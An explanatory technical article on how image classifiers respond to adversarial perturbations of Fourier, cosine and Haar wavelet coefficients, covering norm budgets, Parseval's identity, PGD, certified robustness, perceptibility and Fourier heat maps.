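# Robustness of neural classifiers to perturbations of Fourier, cosine and wavelet coefficients

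## Images as coefficients, and what an adversarial example is

A neural image classifier is a trained function that takes the pixel values of a digital image and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". Small changes to those values, often too faint for a person to notice, can make it return a wrong label, and since about 2014 many researchers have measured this weakness and tried to remove it. Most of them change the pixel values directly. In a smaller body of work, much of it from 2018 to 2022, researchers describe the image as a sum of waves or wave-like patterns and change its coefficients, which are the amounts of each pattern in the image. This lets them study which patterns a classifier depends on, and whether a classifier that withstands changes to pixels also withstands changes to coefficients.

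Take a patch of four pixels, with brightness 90 and 70 in the top row and 50 and 30 in the bottom row. The same patch is a weighted sum of four patterns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}90&70\\50&30\end{pmatrix}=120\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+20\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}+40\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}+0\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

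The weights 120, 20, 40 and 0 are the coefficients, and they contain the same information as the pixels. Each coefficient is found by multiplying the patch by a pattern, pixel by pixel, and adding up the results. The second, for example, is (90 − 70 + 50 − 30)/2 = 20. The patterns are mutually perpendicular and each has length one, so they form an orthonormal basis, and changing to it preserves Euclidean length. The Fourier, cosine and Haar wavelet transforms all produce these four numbers on a patch this small, but their coefficients differ on larger patches.

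### The Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) uses waves that cover the whole image. For an image f of M by N pixels with coefficients F(u,v), the sum given in *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, amounts to

$$f(x,y)=\sum_{u,v}\frac{F(u,v)}{MN}\,(\cos\omega+i\sin\omega),\qquad \omega=2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{M}+\frac{vy}{N}\right)$$

The indices u, from 0 to M − 1, and v, from 0 to N − 1, set the number of cycles across the image in each direction. Every F(u,v) is a complex number whose magnitude is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase, which fixes where the crests fall. Because pixels are real numbers, F(−u,−v) must be the complex conjugate of F(u,v), with indices wrapping round at the edges. Changing one coefficient therefore requires a matching change to its mirror partner, or the pixels become complex. For this reason, Yin, Gontijo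 Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, build their test waves as real images of unit Euclidean norm with at most two non-zero Fourier coefficients, at mirror positions. The factor 1/MN is a convention. Dividing by the square root of MN in both the forward and inverse transforms makes the basis orthonormal, and on a 32 by 32 image this choice rescales every coefficient by 32.

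The discrete cosine transform (DCT) needs only real numbers. Its usual version, type II, turns a row of N pixels into N coefficients, as Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, define it:

$$g_k=\lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{\tfrac1N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{\tfrac2N}\ \text{ for } k>0$$

The same cosines and factors rebuild the pixels from the coefficients. For an image, one applies the formula along the rows and then along the columns.

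The JPEG image format made the DCT familiar. Its specification, from the telecommunications standards committee CCITT (1992), divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from each 8-bit value, and computes for every block

$$S_{vu}=\tfrac14\,C_uC_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

with C equal to 1/√2 at index zero and 1 elsewhere. The encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry in a table and rounds the result, and this rounding is where JPEG discards detail. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, use the same block layout for attacks: a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 784 blocks, each with one coefficient in each of 64 frequency bands. A block DCT therefore keeps a rough record of position, namely the block. A DCT of the whole image does not.

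Each coefficient of the discrete wavelet transform (DWT) has a position and a scale. The simplest form, the Haar transform, computes the four coefficients of the opening example for every 2 by 2 block of the image. The flat-pattern coefficients together form a half-size, blurred copy of the image, called the LL subband (low-pass in both directions). The top-bottom differences form the LH subband, the left-right differences form the HL subband, and the checkerboard coefficients form the HH subband, though some papers swap the names LH and HL. The transform can then be applied to each new LL subband, doubling the scale each time. A 32 by 32 pixel image gives four 16 by 16 subbands, and the next pass splits LL into four 8 by 8 subbands, keeping the total at 1,024 coefficients.

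A row of four pixels that brightens steadily shows how the bases differ. Each line of this table represents the same four pixels, and its squared magnitudes add up to 3,000.

| Orthonormal basis | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| DFT | 50, −10+10i, −10, −10−10i |
| DCT | 50, −22.3, 0, −1.6 |
| Haar | 50, −20, −7.1, −7.1 |

The second and fourth DFT entries are the conjugate pair. Every Fourier wave here repeats after four pixels, so the jump from 40 back to 10 counts as part of the signal and adds weight to the fastest wave, whose coefficient is −10. The DCT has no such jump to represent, so two coefficients hold nearly all of the signal. In the Haar line, the two entries of −7.1 represent the same small step in the left and right pairs of pixels.

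In vision research, *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) had already compared what several image codes localise. A pixel has an exact position but mixes all frequencies, while a Fourier coefficient has an exact frequency but no position. Wavelets are localised in both, but more precision in one means less in the other. Changing one Fourier coefficient and its partner slightly alters almost every pixel, while changing one coefficient at the finest Haar level alters four pixels. No basis is the most compact for every image. Field's example of scattered dots needs about 1% of the pixel values but almost all the Fourier coefficients, while a 256 by 256 image made from ten sine waves needs only ten of its 65,536 Fourier coefficients.

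### Low and high frequencies in photographs

A low-frequency wave completes few cycles across the image and carries broad shading. High frequencies carry fine texture and sharp transitions. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) illustrates this with a tree, whose trunk is mostly low-frequency content and whose leaves are mostly high-frequency content.

Papers use different cutoffs for "low" frequencies. Deng and Karam sort the 64 block-DCT bands by the sum of their two indices and call 10 low, 44 middle and 10 high. Maiya and colleagues number the same bands in JPEG's zigzag order, from coarse to fine, and call bands 0 to 32 low and the rest high. Their low bands include 23 that Deng and Karam call middle, so a result about "low frequencies" in one paper may not hold for the other's definition.

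Most of a photograph's energy, the sum of its squared coefficients, is at low frequencies. Field took six outdoor scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads and found that amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is frequency, so power, its square, fell as 1/f². *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) repeated the measurement on 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels and found an exponent close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* reports that the law holds for collections of quite different natural images, even after a radical recalibration of the data. Single scenes can break the law, and Field gives a field of grass and the night sky as examples.

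The immediate reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, which leaves little for fast waves to describe. Why the exponent should be near 2 is less clear. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, review three proposals: that the visual world looks statistically alike at every scale, that edges by themselves have a 1/f² spectrum, and that the sizes and distances of objects produce the falloff. Field's version of the scale argument is short. If viewing distance makes no difference to the statistics, every octave (a doubling of frequency) must hold equal energy, and a power of k/f² does exactly that in two dimensions:

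$$\int_{f}^{2f}\frac{k}{f'^2}\,2\pi f'\,df'=2\pi k\ln 2$$

Equal energy per octave concentrates energy in the low-frequency coefficients, because lower octaves contain far fewer coefficients. Of the seven octaves between 1 and 128 cycles per picture, the finest contains about three quarters of the coefficients but, under the law, a seventh of the energy, so each fine coefficient is small. Random pixel noise has the same expected energy at every frequency, so it is tiny relative to a photograph's low-frequency content but can be much larger than its high-frequency content. Yin and colleagues therefore call a disturbance "high-frequency" if a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in natural images.

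### Classifiers, attacks and adversarial training

The classifier h(x;θ), with weights θ set by training, takes an image x and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A loss L(h(x;θ),y) measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over a set of labelled images.

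An adversarial example is an image x + δ in which the perturbation δ is small and the classifier's prediction is wrong, although a person would still give the picture its right label. "Small" usually refers to one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The three norms are the largest absolute change to any entry, the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of the absolute changes. For changes of 3, −4, 0 and 0, they are 4, 5 and 7. A perturbation budget consists of a norm, a limit ε on its value, and the basis in which it is measured. Maiya and colleagues allow a largest pixel change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a far bigger set of larger photographs. The basis need not be pixels. *Adversarial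 Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same norms to DCT coefficients and converts the result back to pixels before it reaches the classifier.

An attacker who knows the weights looks for the δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step of size α that increases the loss, returns to the budget if the step has left it, and repeats. For a limit on the largest change the update is

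$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(h(x+\delta;\theta),y)\big)$$

where the projection Π cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. For a Euclidean limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. At each round an attack perturbs the training images for the current weights, and the weights then change so as to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

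$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(h(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big]$$

Awasthi and colleagues note that the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attack steps. The protection applies to the kind of attack used in training.

Robust accuracy and the fool ratio appear throughout this literature. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack. The fool ratio, which Deng and Karam call the fooling rate, is the share of test images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation makes 35 of those 70 wrong and moves 15 of the other 30 from one wrong label to another. The fool ratio is then 50% and the robust accuracy is 35%.

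### Average error, worst-case error and guarantees

A claim that a classifier is "robust to high frequencies" can mean three things, which call for different evidence.

Robustness may refer to average error under a fixed perturbation. The experimenter chooses a disturbance without using the classifier, such as random noise or a single wave of set length, adds it to many images and counts the classifier's mistakes. Fourier heat maps show this kind of error.

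Robustness may instead concern the worst perturbation within a budget, which a search such as PGD tries to find for each image. Random and worst-case perturbations can differ greatly in their effect. If a score is a weighted sum of d inputs, a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length in a random direction typically changes it by 1/√d as much as one in the worst direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the worst direction is about 55 times as effective. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the calculation shows why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against an attack of the same length.

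Confusing these measurements has caused at least one needless dispute. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on noise with the frequency profile of fog, and its accuracy on the most severe simulated fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Maiya and colleagues interpreted this line of work as showing that training on low-frequency perturbations gives no protection at low frequencies. They objected that it had not used adversarial perturbations, and reported that training against low-frequency attacks did protect against them. The findings are compatible because fog is neither an attack nor additive noise, and the classifier that did worse in fog had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

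Guaranteed stability, or certified robustness, is a claim about every perturbation up to some size, including those no attack has found. A failed attack proves little, because a better search might succeed, and Maiya and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on published defences. A certificate rests on a proof. Awasthi and colleagues list interval bound propagation and randomized smoothing among the methods for producing one. Interval bound propagation carries the range of possible input values through the network layer by layer and checks whether another class could score highest. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image, takes a vote, and uses the margin to calculate a radius within which the vote cannot change, with a stated level of confidence. For a given classifier and perturbation budget, the true worst-case accuracy is at least the share of images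 that a valid certificate covers with the correct label, and at most the accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

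## How the same perturbation budget differs between bases

A limit of ε on the Euclidean norm allows the same perturbations whether it is applied to pixels or to coefficients in any orthonormal basis, so a separate coefficient test would add nothing. A limit on the largest change, the sum of the absolute changes or the number of changed entries allows different perturbations for pixels and for coefficients. For example, on one channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest coefficient change can be 32 times the largest pixel change.

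### Euclidean length

Write the transform as a square matrix T whose rows are the basis functions, so that an image x has coefficients Tx. Since T(x + δ) = Tx + Tδ, a pixel perturbation δ always changes the coefficients by Tδ, whatever the image. The rows are perpendicular and have length one, which makes TᵀT the identity matrix. Therefore

$$\|T\delta\|_2^2=(T\delta)^{\top}(T\delta)=\delta^{\top}T^{\top}T\,\delta=\delta^{\top}\delta=\|\delta\|_2^2$$

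This is Parseval's identity. For the DFT, whose entries are complex, the conjugate transpose takes the place of the transpose.

The transform and its inverse both preserve length, so a pixel perturbation has length at most ε exactly when the corresponding coefficient change does. The two Euclidean balls therefore contain the same perturbed images, provided that changes to Fourier coefficients keep the mirror pairs conjugate.

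Searching over coefficients instead of pixels does not help the attacker either. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is T times the gradient with respect to the pixels, and it has the same length. A PGD step of length α on the coefficients is therefore a pixel step of length α expressed in other coordinates, and the projection shrinks both perturbations by the same factor. From the same starting point, the two searches produce the same image at every step, apart from arithmetic error. The results differ only if the attacker is restricted to changing some of the coefficients.

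In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that a classifier's Euclidean radius of robustness at an image is the same in the pixel and DCT bases. Consistent with this, a different team, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, found that robust accuracy under pixel and DCT attacks differed by at most 0.15 percentage points. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers from four training variants, with a Euclidean limit of 0.1 on the attacks.

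### Largest change, sum and count

In any list of n numbers, the largest absolute entry is at most the Euclidean length, which is at most √n times the largest entry. Parseval's identity links the two facts:

$$\|T\delta\|_\infty\le\|T\delta\|_2=\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The same argument for the inverse transform gives ‖δ‖∞ ≤ √n ‖Tδ‖∞. The sum norm lies between the Euclidean length and √n times that length, so it can also grow or shrink by a factor of up to √n.

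With four pixels, √n is 2. Raising all four pixels by e changes the constant DCT coefficient by (e + e + e + e)/2 = 2e. The other three coefficients do not change, because each of their cosines sums to zero along the row. In the Haar basis, changing only the first pixel by a changes the overall-brightness coefficient by a/2, the coefficient that compares the left and right pairs by a/2, the difference within the left pair by a/√2, and the difference within the right pair by 0. The squares of these changes add up to a² because the Haar basis is orthonormal.

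| Perturbation | Basis | Largest change | Sum | Changed entries | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels by e | Pixels | e | 4e | 4 | 2e |
| All four pixels by e | DCT | 2e | 2e | 1 | 2e |
| One pixel by a | Pixels | a | a | 1 | a |
| One pixel by a | Haar | 0.71a | 1.71a | 3 | a |

If the largest allowed change is 1 in both the pixel and Haar bases, neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. A uniform shift of 1 is within the pixel limit but exceeds the Haar limit, because it changes the Haar brightness coefficient by 2, as it does the DCT's. Changing a single pixel by 1.4 exceeds the pixel limit but stays within the Haar limit, because no Haar coefficient changes by more than 0.99.

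Limiting the largest pixel change to ε restricts perturbations to a cube. Applying the same limit to the coefficients of a real orthonormal transform gives a rotated cube, with the same volume but corners in different directions. Fourier coefficients are complex, so limiting their magnitudes gives a different shape. For three pixels, it is a cylinder whose axis is the line of perturbations that change every pixel equally. Its volume is about 12.6ε³, compared with 8ε³ for the cube. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) limit the largest Fourier coefficient in their attack and draw the resulting set beside the usual ones to show how much the shapes differ.

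The number of changed entries can vary even more between bases. Every entry of the n by n orthonormal DFT matrix has magnitude 1/√n. So if a perturbation δ changes s pixels, each Fourier coefficient of δ has magnitude at most ‖δ‖₁/√n, which is at most √(s/n) ‖δ‖₂. If t coefficients change, the squared magnitudes of δ's coefficients sum to at most (ts/n) ‖δ‖₂². By Parseval's identity that sum equals ‖δ‖₂², so ts must be at least n. On a 32 by 32 channel, a perturbation of ten pixels changes at least 103 Fourier coefficients.

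### The conversion factor for real images

One channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so √n is 32. Brightening every pixel by 8/255, a common limit, changes the constant coefficient by 1.0, which is the whole range of a pixel. The full colour image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4, but a DCT applied to each channel separately still changes each coefficient by at most 32 times the largest pixel change. The factor of 55.4 applies when converting a Euclidean guarantee for the whole image into a limit on the change to any one pixel value or coefficient. In either basis, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees stability only up to a largest change of 0.5/55.4, or 0.009, though Awasthi, Jain and colleagues obtain a smaller divisor for classifiers that ignore part of the input.

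The factor √n is a ceiling. The exact factor from pixels to coefficients is the largest sum of absolute entries along a row of T, and the factor back to pixels is the largest such sum down a column. For one 32 by 32 channel the sums are:

| Orthonormal transform | Largest coefficient change if no pixel changes by more than 1 | Largest pixel change if no coefficient changes by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
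| DFT | 32 | 32 |
| DCT of the whole channel | 32 | 26.5 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks | 8 | 7.0 |
| Haar, one pass | 2 | 2 |
| Haar, five passes | 32 | 2.9 |

A limit of 0.06 on every DCT coefficient, which Awasthi, Yu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, could in principle let one pixel change by 1.6, more than its full range. For the Haar transform, the bound depends on whether the limit is set on pixels or coefficients. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) proves that limiting pixel changes to ε keeps changes in Haar coefficients within 2ⁱε after i passes. Each pass adds or subtracts four values and halves the result, so the bound doubles, and a block of pixel changes of size ε whose signs match a Haar pattern reaches it. The paper infers that a classifier robust to small pixel changes is also robust to small wavelet changes.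 This inference requires a bound from coefficients to pixels, which also holds. Each pixel contributes to three detail coefficients at level i, each with weight 1/2ⁱ, so even after many passes a pixel changes by less than three times the largest coefficient change. Robustness to pixel changes up to ε therefore implies robustness to Haar changes up to ε/3.

The classifier determines whether a pixel limit or a coefficient limit of the same size ε allows more damage. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of pixels, w·x. Under the pixel limit, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. The same score is a weighted sum of coefficients with weights Tw, so the worst change under the coefficient limit is ε‖Tw‖₁. Faghri and colleagues prove the Fourier version. If the score is half the sum of four pixels, ‖w‖₁ is 2 and ‖Tw‖₁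 is 1, so the pixel limit allows twice as large a change. If the score is the value of just one of the four pixels, ‖w‖₁ is 1 and the Fourier sum is 2, so the coefficient limit allows twice as large a change. For small perturbations of a neural network's input, the gradient takes the place of w, so one network can have very different robust accuracies under the two limits.

### What breaks the equivalence in practice

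Parseval's identity requires basis functions of length one, but software often leaves the forward DFT unscaled. On a 32 by 32 channel, a Euclidean limit of 0.5 on the unscaled coefficients allows a pixel perturbation of length at most 0.5/32, or about 0.016. Dividing the coefficients by 32 corrects this. A DCT without its factors λ is harder to correct, because the constant coefficient along each row or column is √2 times too large relative to the others. A Euclidean ball of coefficients then corresponds to an ellipsoid in pixel space, and no single rescaling of ε turns it back into a ball.

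Colour conversion has a similar effect. JPEG files usually store brightness and two colour differences instead of red, green and blue, and the matrix that converts between them is not orthonormal. Raising all three colours of a pixel by e produces a change of length 1.73e before conversion and e after it, because the colour differences stay the same. A change of e in blue alone shrinks to about 0.52e.

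Clipping is harder to account for because it can push a perturbation past a coefficient limit, though never past a pixel limit. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so after an attack on coefficients produces an image, the software replaces any value outside that range with the nearest allowed value. This never increases the change to a pixel, but it can increase the change to a coefficient. Suppose an attack adds a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by e to a pure white patch of 32 by 32 pixels. In the five-pass Haar basis, only the finest diagonal coefficients change, by 2e each. White pixels cannot become brighter, so clipping removes the raised half of the checkerboard and the patch darkens overall. Its brightness coefficient falls by 512e/32 = 16e, which is eight times the largest coefficient change before clipping.

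An attacker who clips only at the end optimises a perturbation that the classifier never receives. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, note that APGD, a widely used variant of PGD, relies on clipping afterwards, while some later methods stay within the valid range throughout the search. Late clipping may explain an odd result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. With a Euclidean limit of 1, the best-protected classifier of Awasthi, Yu and colleagues scored 71.8% against the pixel attack and 84.5% against the DCT attack, which they clipped after computing it. Both attacks could choose from the same valid images, so the gap reflects how well each search worked, and the lower figure is the better estimate of worst-case accuracy.

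Rounding can erase a small perturbation. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so saving it removes any change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.0018 and would be lost. JPEG instead rounds coefficients, more coarsely at high frequencies. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) finds that at quality setting 50, 56.5% of high-frequency energy remains, compared with at least 95% at low frequencies. Two perturbations of equal length can therefore differ in length after saving.

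Some transforms are not orthonormal at all. Undecimated wavelets keep a coefficient for every position and so produce more coefficients than there are pixels. The basis functions then form what mathematicians call a frame. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, build an attack on such a transform and give the condition that takes the place of Parseval's identity, with Ψ for the transform and two positive constants A and B:

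$$A\,\|\delta\|_2^2\le\|\Psi\delta\|_2^2\le B\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

An orthonormal basis has A = B = 1. A transform that lists every pixel twice has A = B = 2 and stretches every perturbation by √2. When A is smaller than B, as with the non-orthogonal wavelets in JPEG 2000, the stretch depends on direction, and a ball of coefficient changes corresponds to an ellipsoid of pixel changes. In a redundant transform, most lists of coefficients don't correspond to any image. If an attacker changes one of two copies of a pixel by a, the usual inverse averages the copies and the pixel changes by a/2. Kouni and colleagues therefore allow only coefficient changes that a pixel perturbation can produce.

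For a fair comparison with pixel attacks, they choose ε so that their ellipsoid has the same volume as the pixel cube. In high dimensions, this is a loose match. For 3,072 values, a Euclidean ball with the cube's volume has a radius of about 27ε, so it would allow a single value to change by about 27 times the pixel limit. Duhme and colleagues instead choose, for each norm, the ε that cuts accuracy to a third of its normal level. This suits their aim of comparing the shapes of perturbations, but it fixes in advance the damage that a robustness test is meant to measure.

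### Budgets and visibility

Researchers usually justify a small perturbation limit by saying that people will not notice the change. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues tested this for the pixel limit. They took CIFAR-10 images, picked k DCT coefficients at random and added random changes of size up to c/√k, with c chosen so that no pixel changed by more than 0.09. With k = 1, the whole change goes into one wave, and the pattern is easy to see. As k increases under the same pixel limit, the change is spread over many weak waves, and the pattern fades. They conclude that an imperceptible perturbation should be small in the DCT basis, and perhaps in the pixel basis too.

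The evidence is a panel of pictures, without observer tests or detection rates, and the pixel limit of 0.09 is nearly three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The perturbations may also differ in energy. A sum of many random waves reaches its peak at only a few pixels, so if the peak stays at 0.09, the sum has a smaller Euclidean length than the single wave, which may explain some of the fading. Still, the single wave is visible, so a pixel limit of this size does not guarantee invisibility.

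Conversely, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues ran PGD on the DCT coefficients of CIFAR-10 images and obtained perturbed images that look unchanged, even though the largest pixel change is well above 0.03, the value they cite as the accepted threshold. A small pixel change is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a perturbation to go unnoticed.

The DCT limit predicts visibility better in these examples, but a single limit for all coefficients still does not match human vision. Experiments with striped patterns, cited in *Human perception in computer vision* (2017), show that the faintest contrast people can see depends on spatial frequency. Deng and Karam give each of the 64 block-DCT bands its own limit, based on a model of the smallest difference a viewer notices. In the model, this threshold is lowest at one frequency and rises on either side of it. Frequency is measured in cycles per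 degree of the viewer's visual field, so the right limits change with viewing distance. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) uses the same model and finds that raising the high-frequency limits above the threshold makes the attack stronger without making it much more visible.

According to *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a study of attacks with a limit on the sum of absolute pixel changes, a less concentrated perturbation does not necessarily have lower perceptual distortion. The study measures concentration and distortion separately.

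Tests with people confirm that the pixel limit is a poor guide to how visible a perturbation is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that handle both images and text, all limited to a maximum pixel change of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to pick half the images, these percentages can be used to rank the attacks by visibility, but not to estimate how often people would notice one unprompted.

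More elaborate measures of image similarity have not solved the problem. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for collecting human judgements of adversarial images, compared such measures with people's ratings. TOPIQ agreed best with the ratings overall, but its correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3.

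## Testing a classifier one frequency at a time

A perturbation has the same Euclidean length whether it is measured in pixels or in orthonormal coefficients, so length is a fair measure for comparing frequencies. One can add a wave of a single frequency to a set of test images, count the classifier's mistakes, and repeat with a wave of the same length at another frequency. Yin and colleagues collected such counts in a grid called the Fourier heat map, with one cell for each frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) used a similar grid in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* to find the most damaging wave, then added it to every image as an attack.

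### Making a Fourier heat map

The map starts from a real wave of length one. For a single colour channel of M by N pixels, it is

$$U_{u,v}(x,y)=A\cos\left(2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{M}+\frac{vy}{N}\right)-\varphi\right)$$

where u and v count the cycles in each direction, φ is the phase, and A makes the squares of all the values add up to one. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the wave as a cosine in this way and point out that it matches the definition of Yin and colleagues, who start from one Fourier coefficient and its mirror partner.

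The MIT Lincoln Laboratory function *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases* builds Fourier basis waves, and its documentation lists those for a 3 by 3 grid. The wave with one cycle from left to right has the values 0.33, 0.12 and −0.46 in every row. The squares of its nine values add up to one, and in orthonormal scaling it has two non-zero coefficients, each of magnitude 0.71. The nine grid positions give only five different waves, because a position and its mirror partner give the same wave. A 32 by 32 grid gives 514 different waves.

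To perturb an image, Yin and colleagues multiply the wave by a chosen norm s, draw a random sign for each colour channel, add the result and clip the pixel values. For channel c with random sign r,

$$\tilde X_c=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(X_c+r_c\,s\,U_{u,v}\big)$$

The classifier labels the perturbed images, and its error rate determines the colour of the cell at (u,v) and of the mirror cell. The experimenter repeats this for each remaining frequency. A CIFAR-10 map made from 1,000 images takes about half a million classifications. The method needs no gradients or search.

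The same procedure can show where a disturbance grows inside a network. Yin and colleagues feed in a clean image and its perturbed version, measure the Euclidean distance between a layer's two outputs, and average it over many images. Their code, *frequency analysis*, has an option to rescale each layer's map to a maximum of 1. With that option on, the colours show which frequencies change a layer's output most but not by how much, so they can't be used to compare two networks.

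### Ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set s to 4 and averaged over 1,000 random test images. They compared three copies of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. The first had ordinary training, the second had Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 to the training images, and the third had adversarial training.

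The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies, but they also shrank the region of low error around the lowest frequencies.

Some of that loss comes from mistakes on clean images, which every cell of a heat map includes. The three networks misclassify about 4%, 6% and 13% of clean images. Clean error does not explain the whole loss, at least for Gaussian augmentation. When Yin and colleagues added noise of norm 8 that contained only the 3 by 3 block of lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the others. The ordinary and noise-trained networks differ too little in clean error to explain that gap.

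The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50, another convolutional network, with s at 15.7 and the entire validation set. Again, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and Gaussian augmentation, now with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, made the network somewhat less robust at low frequencies but more robust at high ones. Instead of an adversarially trained network, the ImageNet comparison included one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. This network had the largest area of low error around the centre of the map.

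These ImageNet maps show only the central 63 by 63 square of frequencies, or 8% of the cells in a 224 by 224 grid. They extend to 31 cycles across the image in each direction, far short of the 112 cycles of the finest detail an image of this size can hold.

### How large the waves are

The norms of 4 and 15.7 appear to apply to each colour channel separately. *frequency analysis* describes each wave as an array with the height and width of the image and no colour dimension, and Soklaski and colleagues state that they scale the wave to the chosen norm and then add it to every channel.

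Over whole cycles a squared cosine averages one half, so a wave of amplitude a has

$$s^2=\frac{a^2MN}{2},\qquad a=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{MN}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the amplitude is 4 × √2/32, or 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 15.7 × √2/224, or 0.10. These amplitudes equal 45/255 and 25/255, about six times the usual limits of 8/255 and 4/255 for attacks on pixels. If the norm covered all three channels together, the amplitudes would be 0.10 and 0.06, still more than three times the usual limits.

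| Test | Largest pixel change | Length per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map, CIFAR-10 | 45/255 | 4 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato's wave, CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 0.89 |
| Usual pixel attack, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at most 1.0 |
| Heat map, ImageNet | 25/255 | 15.7 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato's wave, ImageNet | 10/255 or 20/255 | 6.2 or 12.4 |
| Usual pixel attack, ImageNet | 4/255 | at most 3.5 |

Heat maps and small-budget attacks therefore measure different things. A heat map shows the average error under one large, plainly visible wave, whereas PGD can combine any number of frequencies in a small change.

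A mixture of waves can have the same effect as a single wave while being much smaller. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,024 wave coefficients in a real orthonormal basis. Changing the score by 4 takes a single wave with a Euclidean norm of 4, but an equal mixture of all 1,024 waves needs a norm of only 0.125. A network could therefore withstand every wave in a heat map but fail against a much smaller mixture.

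A network with low error at the centre of a map can still be vulnerable to low-frequency attacks. Yin and colleagues say that an adversarial search restricted to low frequencies should easily find errors in their ordinary network. Conversely, a frequency that causes high error at amplitude 45/255 may be harmless at 8/255, because a neural network's response need not grow in proportion to the perturbation.

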